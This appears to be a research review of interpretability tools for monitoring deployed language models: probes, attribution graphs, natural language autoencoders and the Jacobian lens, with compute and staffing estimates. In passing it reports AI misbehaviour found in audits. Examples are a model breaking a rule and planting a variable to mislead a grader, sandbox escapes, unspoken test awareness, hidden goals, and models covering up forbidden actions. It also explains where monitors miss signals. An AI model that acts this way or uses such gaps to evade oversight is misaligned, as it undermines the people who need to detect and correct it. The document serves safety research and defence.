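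Averaging also weakens brief signals. If a concept is present on only 5 tokens of a 500-token turn, its average strength over the turn is 1% of its strength on those tokens. A single malicious line in a long web page could disappear, so turn-level graphs are better for showing how a conversation developed than for finding one hidden instruction.

### Running a detector on every token

An always-on monitor can find which features are active by running only the encoder on activations the model has already computed. It does not need a graph, and often does not need the decoders. The table gives rough compute estimates for Gemma 2 2B and the 2-million-feature CLT, counting two operations per parameter.

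| What runs on each token | Operations | Share of the model's own compute |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 5.2 billion | 100% |
| Linear probe at one layer | 4,608 | 0.0001% |
| Linear probes at all 26 layers | 120,000 | 0.002% |
| 1,000 selected CLT features | 4.6 million | 0.1% |
| Full CLT encoder | 9.2 billion | about 180% |

The full encoder would nearly triple the compute needed to run the model. The ratio is similar for the 9B model and its 5-million-feature CLT, where the encoder would take about 36 billion operations and the model takes 18 billion. The ratio depends on the size of the dictionary. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT has only 1.2 million features for an 8-billion-parameter model, so its encoder would add about 60% to the model's compute.

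Reading only selected features avoids almost all of this computation. Reading one feature takes as many operations as running a linear probe, because both compute one dot product. A team could therefore watch a thousand features for deception, harmful requests and test awareness with negligible compute, but it would have to choose them in advance.

A monitor can compute only the features it watches if the dictionary uses JumpReLU, because each feature has its own threshold. TopK keeps only the strongest features, so the monitor has to compute all of them to determine which are active. Zhuo and colleagues' version ranks features from all layers together, so the monitor can't determine whether an early-layer feature is active until the model has almost finished processing the token.

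Fixed thresholds could replace the ranking, but this would lose some accuracy. Zhuo and colleagues tested this with a form of BatchTopK that switches to thresholds after training. The switch raised the unexplained variance from 27.0% to 29.0%, and the thresholds were most biased for rare features, which may be the ones a safety monitor needs.

A monitor that uses high reconstruction error as a warning needs the full encoder and the decoders of the active features. With 100 active features, the decoders add only about 6 million operations per token. But storing all the decoders would take about 120 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, more than a single H100 has.

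Building a graph for every token would take far more compute than any of these options. With a 1,000-token context and 7,500 features, the backward passes could take up to 7.5 million times as much compute as generating one token. Tracing skips the MLP layers and the calculation of attention patterns, which might reduce this by a factor of ten or more, but hundreds of thousands of times as much compute is still too much for live traffic.

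### What each approach can catch

| | Probe or selected features on all traffic | Attribution graph on demand |
|---|---|---|
| What it can find | Known warning signs in any conversation | Unexpected steps in a chosen conversation |
| Delay | Almost none | Minutes of compute and hours of analyst time |
| Scale | Every token | About 72 graphs a day per H100, at 20 minutes each |
| What someone must choose first | The property to detect | The prompt and the output to explain |

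The difference in delay matters most for agents. A probe could stop an agent before it runs a dangerous command, but a graph would normally explain the command only after the damage was done. A developer could make the agent wait for a graph before a rare, irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's database, but few users would accept the wait for routine work.

Ameisen and colleagues regard exploration without a prior hypothesis as one of the main benefits of attribution graphs, but someone still has to suspect a prompt enough to trace it. Even if the full encoder ran on all traffic, someone would still have to choose which features should trigger an alarm.

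### A two-stage scheme

A developer could combine the two approaches by running a low-compute detector on every conversation and tracing some of those it flags. Suppose a small model like Gemma 2 2B handles 10 million conversations a day, each 1,000 tokens long, and 100 of them are harmful. A linear probe catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 10,000.

One H100 running at half its peak speed would finish the probe's arithmetic for the whole day in about a tenth of a second. Tracing one token from each of the 10,080 flagged conversations, at 20 minutes each, would take 3,360 GPU-hours, or 140 H100s running all day. The developer instead traces a random 200, which takes about 67 GPU-hours. About a quarter of the graphs give a useful explanation, the rate Anthropic's researchers reported for the prompts they tried.

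| Stage | Conversations per day | Harmful ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| Flagged by the probe | 10,080 | 80 |
| Traced | 200 | 1.6 |
| Usefully explained | 50 | 0.4 |

The developer would get a useful explanation of a harmful conversation about twice every five days. Most of the tracing would go to false alarms, so the improvement that takes the least compute is to sort the flags first. If a language model read the flagged conversations and kept 90% of the harmful ones but only 2% of the harmless ones, 72 harmful and 200 harmless conversations would remain. Tracing all 272 would take 91 GPU-hours and explain about 18 harmful conversations a day, although the language model's reading would take additional compute.

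Tracing every flagged conversation would still not find the 20 harmful ones that the probe missed. If a new kind of attack lowered the probe's catch rate from 80% to 10%, the developer could use graphs to explain at most 10 of the 100 harmful conversations.

Tracing random conversations that the probe did not flag would hardly help. The 20 harmful conversations it missed are spread among almost 10 million, so a developer who traced 100 a day would find one about once every 14 years.

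The developer would therefore find more harm by using additional compute on the first stage. A second detector that caught half of the missed cases would raise the total from 80 to 90. It could be a probe at another layer, a set of selected features or a check for high reconstruction error. Even the full CLT encoder would take only about 52 H100-hours a day at half of peak speed, less than tracing the 200 conversations. Real systems often run less efficiently, so the actual figure would probably be higher. Nobody has shown that the full encoder would catch more than a good set of probes.

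The developer could save the text of conversations and run the flagged ones through the model again when it wants to trace them. This would avoid storing activations from every layer, which would take about 1.2 petabytes a day. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model, and a dictionary that fits it, for as long as it might want to investigate.

For a flagged conversation, the developer could trace the probe's score instead of the next word, as Palit and colleagues did. *circuit-tracer* allows this because users can choose any direction in the model's activations as the target. The developer could then use the features behind a false alarm to decide which harmless examples to add to the probe's training data.

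Graphs can also improve the first stage by revealing a warning sign that nobody had thought to look for. Once interventions have confirmed that a feature matters, the developer can add it to the always-on monitor, which takes about 4,600 operations per token, and search the saved conversations for earlier cases.

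## Human review: the work of reading and labelling graphs

Once the software has computed an attribution graph, a person has to work out what it means, which usually takes much longer than computing it. Even after pruning, Ameisen and colleagues' graphs often had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Anthropic said in March 2025 that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives about two hours per prompt for an experienced analyst. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, put full annotation at one to two hours. All three figures seem to be estimates rather than timed measurements.

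### What the analyst does

The analyst first labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most and checking which output tokens it promotes or suppresses. Features that respond to a particular word or promote one are the easiest to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and the analyst may also need to look at the features they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by an automated system, but generally found human labels more reliable.

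Reviewers next group features into supernodes, and the right grouping depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues grouped some features because they were active in similar contexts, and others because they had similar effects or edges. Their supernode for Michael Jordan included a feature that responded more strongly to the word "synergy". Clustering features automatically by decoder vectors or graph connections was not enough.

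The analyst then uses judgement again to choose the paths that seem to matter, and tests them with interventions. The published diagrams often leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much these simplified diagrams explained, and left readers to judge whether the supernodes made sense. Two careful analysts could draw different diagrams from the same graph.

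### Labelling errors in simple addition

Addition provides an unusually strict test of feature labels, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when a feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts alone.

One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but it seemed to represent sums ending in 5 because of the text that followed the points where it was active. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but if the feature represented all sums ending in 5, it would also be active on 32 + 63. The researchers also had trouble telling whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in the texts.

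They expect labels to be less accurate for refusals, where there may be dozens of features with slightly different meanings and no complete set of cases to check them against. For example, a feature labelled "harmful request" might respond only to questions about weapons, so an alarm based on that label would miss most other harmful requests.

### Feature splitting

A label can be accurate and still cover only part of a concept. In *feature splitting*, a dictionary learns many narrow features instead of the general one an analyst wants. For example, the twelve "during" prompts described earlier had no active feature in common, perhaps because each feature represents a different kind of context that calls for the word. In *feature absorption*, a related problem, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for US cities might then activate on every US city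 except New York and Los Angeles.

Analysts work around feature splitting by grouping the narrow features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues call this labor-intensive and think it probably loses information. It also makes it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism, because different features from the same group may be active on each.

For a monitor, splitting means that one graph is a poor basis for an alarm. Suppose a dictionary divides "hiding an error" among 20 features, and each case activates three of them at random. An analyst traces one case and sets an alarm on its three features. The chance that another case activates none of them is

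$$\binom{17}{3}\Big/\binom{20}{3}=\frac{680}{1140}\approx 60\%$$

so the alarm would miss most new cases.

### Software that labels and groups features

Birardi's method, *probe prompting*, tests features on new prompts instead of texts from a large collection. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model lists concepts such as Dallas, Texas and capitals, and the software runs a short prompt about each. Fixed rules then label a feature "Texas" if it is most active on that word, or "say Austin" if it is most active on "is" just before "Austin". A person only has to check the list of concepts.

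On five prompts, the average completeness score was 0.90 for the full pruned graphs and 0.83 for the features this method selected. The replacement score fell from 0.70 to 0.54. These scores depend on which features the software keeps, so they would be the same if every label were wrong. They also do not measure agreement with a human analyst. A later version, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2026), points out that researchers often do not test automatic labels by intervention.

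In a simpler approach, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five example texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sort the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585.

The results were compared with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick which one of ten described features belonged to it. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the supernode's features.

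| Who formed the groups | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Software, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Software, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The software had an advantage on the feature test because it grouped features using the same kind of descriptions that the test used. People may have used other criteria, such as the features' edges. Neither test measures whether people and software grouped the same features together.

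A more direct test used 100 questions about capitals, where the right intermediate step was already known. The software found a supernode for the state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed features that were in the graph. Suppressing the supernodes it found made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

The method did badly on arithmetic. Across about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had labels that named a step in the calculation. Most labels just named digits or symbols in the prompt. Even so, in a sample of 20 graphs from these problems, the supernodes scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a supernode is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works.

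*ADAG* compares human and automatic descriptions more directly. An expert and a language model described the same eight groups of neurons, using the same data. Another model then used each description to predict which input tokens drove the group and which outputs it promoted. For inputs, the average correlation between predicted and true values was 0.78 with the expert's descriptions and 0.77 with the language model's. For outputs, it was 0.65 and 0.81. The language model had 20 attempts at each description, and only the best one counted. A person still had to choose how many groups the software should form.

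### Agents that run the experiments

Automating the interventions as well requires an AI agent that can design and run experiments. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 small transformers with 163 parts whose roles were known. For each part, the agent made observations, proposed a role and tested it with an intervention. If the test refuted the proposed role, the agent tried again, making at most three attempts.

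The agent chose the right general type of role for 79% of the parts with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it correctly described the overall task of 83% of the circuits with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its detailed descriptions of the parts were weaker, averaging 0.59 out of 1 with the best model. The stronger models usually proposed ideas that fitted their observations, but often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code runs finished without an error. Newer models probably write more reliable code.

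The agents ranked differently on a real circuit, made up of ten parts of Llama 3 8B that together add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight parts correctly and two partly correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it treated signals that only accompanied the answer as causes of it. A benchmark score alone is therefore not enough for a developer to choose an agent.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of six circuits by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 with published ones. The agent did fairly well, but the comparison was unreliable. Claude could recite one of the circuits from memory, including the roles of individual attention heads. Some of the experts' labels were also doubtful. Researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token, but in a sample of 150 texts that token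 received the most attention only 42% of the time. The agent's results also varied substantially between runs.

In both studies, the researchers told the agent which parts of the model to explain, so neither tested a whole investigation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that tools for looking inside a model, such as activation oracles, have not clearly improved agents' results, and that agents can work from the model's behaviour alone. Before building graphs, a developer could check whether an agent does just as well by questioning the model alone.

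### What a team of ten could examine

Ten analysts who each spent six hours a day on graphs, at two hours per graph, could examine 30 flagged prompts a day. They could examine 60 if a graph took one hour, or 20 if it took three. At the success rate Anthropic's researchers reported, about a quarter of the 30 graphs would give a useful explanation. Each graph would cover a single output token of a short prompt, so a long agent transcript would probably take more time.

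The hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day had 10,080 flagged conversations, or 272 after a language model had sorted them.

| Flagged prompts per day | Analysts needed at two hours each | Time per graph for a team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2 hours |
| 272 | 91 | 13 minutes |
| 10,080 | 3,360 | 21 seconds |

Compute is a small part of the cost. At $3 per GPU-hour, computing the 272 graphs would cost about $270, while reading them would take 544 hours of expert work.

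Automation would have to remove nearly 90% of that work for the team to cover all 272. Automating only the labelling and grouping might not be enough. If those tasks take up half of the two hours, automating them completely would only raise the team's capacity from 30 graphs a day to 60, so the software would also have to run most of the interventions.

Software would have to select which of the 10,080 graphs people review. Patel and colleagues tried this with 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences. A language model rated the annotated graphs, and the researchers reviewed ten and found two interesting. Annotating all 1,000 would cost about $50 at the lower price, while doing it by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

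The same selection rate would leave the team about 100 graphs a day, or 36 minutes for each. But the researchers reviewed only the selected graphs, so nobody knows how many interesting ones the software rejected. Measuring this would take a lot of time. Even if the team spent a whole day reading 30 rejected graphs and found nothing interesting, as many as 9.5% of the rejected graphs, or about 950 a day, could still be interesting, at 95% confidence.

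### Trusting the AI that reads the graph

An AI reader can give a convincing explanation without using the evidence. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, 31 of their circuits without a set procedure. It ran a causal intervention in 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and guessed the task from examples without loading the model in four. It still identified the task as often as the agent that followed the full procedure, so no one could tell from its accuracy that it had skipped tests. An AI reader that sees a flagged conversation could likewise explain it from the text and ignore the graph.

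A safety team could check whether its AI reader's explanation comes from the graph by occasionally giving it a scrambled graph. If the explanation stayed the same, the team would know that it had not. Haklay and colleagues ran a similar test, mixing increasing amounts of scrambled data into their agent's experimental results. The agent's accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled.

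A reader can also leave out the most important feature. Patel and colleagues instructed their model to leave features ungrouped if they had no meaningful connection to the prompt and output. This makes graphs easier to read, but the model might leave out a feature for recognising a test because it looks irrelevant to a routine coding request. The model also receives the original prompt at every stage of grouping, so an attacker could try to put instructions for it in the prompt. A safety team would need to check for both problems.

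Wrong labels are easier to catch, because interventions can show that they are wrong. *ADAG* analysed a prompt that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. Without intervention, 28% of replies were harmful. The table shows how that share changed when the researchers switched off or doubled four of the groups the software had labelled.

| Automatic label | Harmful replies, group off | Harmful replies, group doubled |
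|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Switching off "pills safety redirect" made harmful replies much more common, as its label suggests. But the other two labels were misleading: switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful replies, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. A developer who relied on those two labels to fix the model could have made it more dangerous.

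A team could therefore require the AI reader to predict the effect of each intervention before separate software runs it. Analysts could then focus on the predictions that failed. This would expose many wrong labels, but not features the reader left out.

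## What laboratories use on the models they deploy

In published accounts, laboratories monitor live traffic with probes and language-model classifiers. They use attribution graphs in audits before release, where a few investigators study a few transcripts. Two newer tools that describe a model's internal state in words are now alternatives to attribution graphs in these audits.

### Probes on traffic to Gemini

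Google DeepMind runs activation probes on the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the development work on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Malicious requests closely resemble those from people defending their own systems, so a crude detector would block a lot of useful work. A second language model could read every conversation, but it might double the cost of the service if it were as capable as Gemini. A probe instead uses activations that Gemini has already computed.

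The main difficulty was long prompts. The simplest probe scores each token's activation **x**ⱼ with one direction **w** and averages over the *n* tokens:

$$f_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j$$

Suppose 20 malicious tokens score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.2, just above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens it is −0.99, and the probe misses the attack. Training on long prompts would help, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised training costs more than tenfold. They changed how the probe combines its scores instead. Their MultiMax probe passes each activation through a small neural network to get **y**ⱼ, then adds up the highest score that each of its *H* heads gives to any token:

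$$f_{\text{MultiMax}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\;\mathbf{v}_h^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j$$

The selected probe takes weighted averages over sliding windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The 20 malicious tokens would then score 5 in a prompt of any length. Keeping the highest average also gives a long harmless prompt more chances to set off a false alarm, so tests on ordinary long conversations matter as much as tests on attacks.

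The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The two methods can be combined in a *cascade*, in which the probe clears prompts that score below one threshold, flags those above another, and passes the rest to a language model. A cascade with Flash beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, which implies that Flash processed only about 2% of the prompts. Sending 8% to Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues built on work by Anthropic's researchers, who had studied similar cascades and found probes a cost-effective way to detect misuse and jailbreaks.

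The error rate that Kramár and colleagues use to compare detectors combines missed attacks with false alarms and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, so it does not measure the share of users whom the system wrongly flags. The probes did little against attackers who kept adapting their prompts, and jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained a partial problem. Most importantly for a safety monitor, these probes check what the user sends. The results are good evidence that probes can catch misuse at scale, but detecting a model that deceives its user on its own initiative is a different task, with far fewer labelled examples.

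### Anthropic's classifiers

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, also has safety classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), an older Claude model answers the blocked request, so after a false alarm the user usually gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

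In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these two areas account for all the blocks, cybersecurity made up roughly three quarters of them under Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the blocks that were eliminated were probably mistakes. The number of blocks is not a false-alarm rate, because it includes correct blocks. It also doesn't show how much reading activations, as opposed to text, contributes to the classifiers' accuracy.

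### Audits before release

Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards for approved organisations. Anthropic rated its risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Help Net Security lists interpretability research among the company's evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

In a behavioural test, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine the model), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes it harder to predict how they would behave outside tests. A low rate is weaker evidence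 if the model recognised the test, which it may do without mentioning it in its output. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have therefore looked for this suspicion in the models' activations.

### Natural language autoencoders

For its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that turns an activation into a few short passages of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* (AV) receives an activation **h** from one layer and writes a description *z*. The *reconstructor* (AR) sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the squared error, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

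$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\mathbf{h}-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right],\qquad z\sim\mathrm{AV}(\mathbf{h})$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same aim, but its bottleneck is a list of features rather than ordinary language. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of text, because without this step the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, though nothing in the loss requires those descriptions to be true or even readable. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

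The tool has been most useful for suggesting what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before any plausible clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In a transcript from the training of Mythos Preview, the model broke an instruction not to use macros, then added a variable declaring that it had used none. The descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model's written output never mentioned one.

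To measure unspoken test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work (4%), both about designing evaluations. With so few controls, the true rate of such flags could be as high as 14%, so exceeding 5% is weak evidence of test awareness. Stronger evidence for the method is that the measured rate moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from test awareness.

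Sampling can also miss awareness that the model puts in writing. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the measured awareness of being tested was lower than what the model expressed in its responses. If a response of 5,000 tokens mentions the test in a passage of 20, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about an 18% chance of including any of that passage. Even descriptions of tokens next to such passages showed no awareness.

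### Known errors of the descriptions

The verbalizer's descriptions often contain made-up details. For example, its description of a text about Korean history may include a chronicle that the text never mentions. Statements about the general theme are more reliable, as are statements that recur over several neighbouring tokens. The researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about the model's intentions. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so its descriptions could include its own inferences as if they were contents of the activation.

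This possibility complicates the tool's best result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause even without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The researchers trained both tools on the same layer and excluded the documents that had taught the model about these biases. However, the autoencoder's verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already contained some information from those documents, whereas the SAE learned its features from general text. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals.

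An autoencoder of this kind still covers only one layer. The one that exposed the hidden goal was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model. Others, trained on a layer two thirds of the way through, produced descriptions that mentioned individual biases but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. The descriptions also don't show how information from different layers combines, so Anthropic returned to attribution graphs for that. For the tool result that Opus 4.6 misreported, the descriptions suggested an explanation, and Anthropic then checked it with a graph.

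The method takes so much compute that it is practical only for selected passages. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would take about 500,000. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

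### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces a second new tool, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, which produces single words and needs far less computation. The lens measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later, averaged over many contexts.

To build it, the researchers make a linear estimate of how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ would alter the stream at the last layer, at the same token or any later one. They average these estimates over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer:

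$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t},\qquad \mathrm{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\right)$$

*W*_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into scores for words. The lens replaces the remaining layers with one linear step.

Averaging a direction's effect across contexts separates directions that generally make the model more likely to mention a concept from those that do so only in a particular context. In a made-up example, one direction raises the score of the word "fake" by 2, 1 and 3 in three contexts, for an average of 2. Another raises it by 6 in one context but lowers it by 3 in each of the others, for an average of 0, so only the first would appear in the lens as "fake".

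When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code containing a bug or search results containing a prompt injection (an instruction planted by an attacker), the lens showed words for the bug or the injection. In safety tests, it showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output did not reveal such thoughts. It sometimes also showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could expose malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

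The lens does part of what crosscoders were designed to do. Its vocabulary is the same at every layer, so an analyst can follow the word "fake" through the model without training a dictionary or labelling its features. Each word also has its own direction at each layer, which a team can obtain without labelled examples. Apart from a rescaling step, scoring a word takes a single dot product, as with a linear probe. The paper does not establish how often an alarm based on this score would be wrong on live traffic.

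The basic lens covers only concepts named by a single token. In roughly the first third of the model, its output is mostly noise. Some positions also distort the average. For example, if 99 positions give a value of 1 and one gives −200, the average is about −1. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this distortion by grouping similar activations, fitting a matrix to each group and learning weights that mostly discard the bad groups. Their J++ lens more reliably picked out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

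Even with better averaging, the lens finds only what the model is ready to put into words. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked these representations, models could no longer do more complex reasoning but still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts. The lens might therefore miss a harmful behavior that needs little reasoning.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the new approach, which is to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose those where the team's skills give it an advantage, and measure progress by experiment. The team believed this approach had already proved more promising. The paper's opening example is Anthropic's test-awareness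 experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which needed only a direction in the activations, not a full account of the model's computation. The team's earlier comparison of SAEs with linear probes had also supported the change.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

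Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read text may catch less. Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Claude models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators need to know what the model was responding to and have an explanation they can give to the public. Lindsey wants tools that read activations to catch this behaviour as it happens, in both training and use. That goes well beyond the misuse probes on Gemini.

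Neither laboratory has dropped sparse dictionaries. DeepMind's team released Gemma Scope 2 in the same year it changed direction, and Der and colleagues published work on turn-averaged SAEs through Anthropic in June 2026.

### The case for the longer programme

*Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse engineering neural networks. It lists Chris Olah, Lee Sharkey and David Bau, among others. It classes the approach as aimed at the worst case. Quick tools are weakest in that case, because a probe requires someone to have thought of the danger, and a description in words requires the model to be able to express it.

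Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, that a model with a hidden backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words even when a mechanistic method can detect it. They don't know how common it is for models to hold information they can't verbalize, and it did not stop their own audits from succeeding. But if a model can't put a dangerous mechanism into words, better descriptions will not help, and someone will have to trace the computation.

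Supporters also point to the potential benefits of fully understanding a model. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a future in which developers switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating and scan every deployed model for deception in real time. Cammarata's claim that researchers can now understand most neurons, in models with up to trillions of parameters, has made this future seem closer to some. The essay acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong and cites Olah's warning that much of a network might remain unobservable. thezvi considers the work an important update but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. These potential benefits are a reason to fund the research, but they are not evidence that today's graphs are accurate enough for a monitor.

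### What a laboratory's choice of tool proves

A tool that runs on live traffic has to be fast, take little compute and raise few enough false alarms that users tolerate it. Probes have met these conditions on Gemini for one kind of misuse, but there is no comparable evidence for any cross-layer method.

A tool's absence from deployment proves much less. A team that wants results within 6 to 18 months will pass over a method that might take five years, however good it eventually becomes. Cost can also rule out a method that finds things others miss, especially at a laboratory that releases new models every few months.

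The Gemini probes and DeepMind's statement of priorities reflect one team's judgement rather than two independent ones, because Kramár, Engels, Nanda and others worked on both. Lindsey's judgement in the change at Anthropic carries some extra weight, because Lindsey led the best-known case studies with attribution graphs and is familiar with what graphs can do.

The use of the newer tools in audits does not show that they are reliable either. Natural language autoencoders gave only weak evidence when Anthropic investigated the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with AI agents that compared their autoencoders with SAEs, but not with crosscoders or attribution graphs. Extending that test would measure the tools more fairly. Researchers could give each agent one of these tools and the same number of GPU-hours, then count how many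 hidden goals it finds in models it has not seen before.
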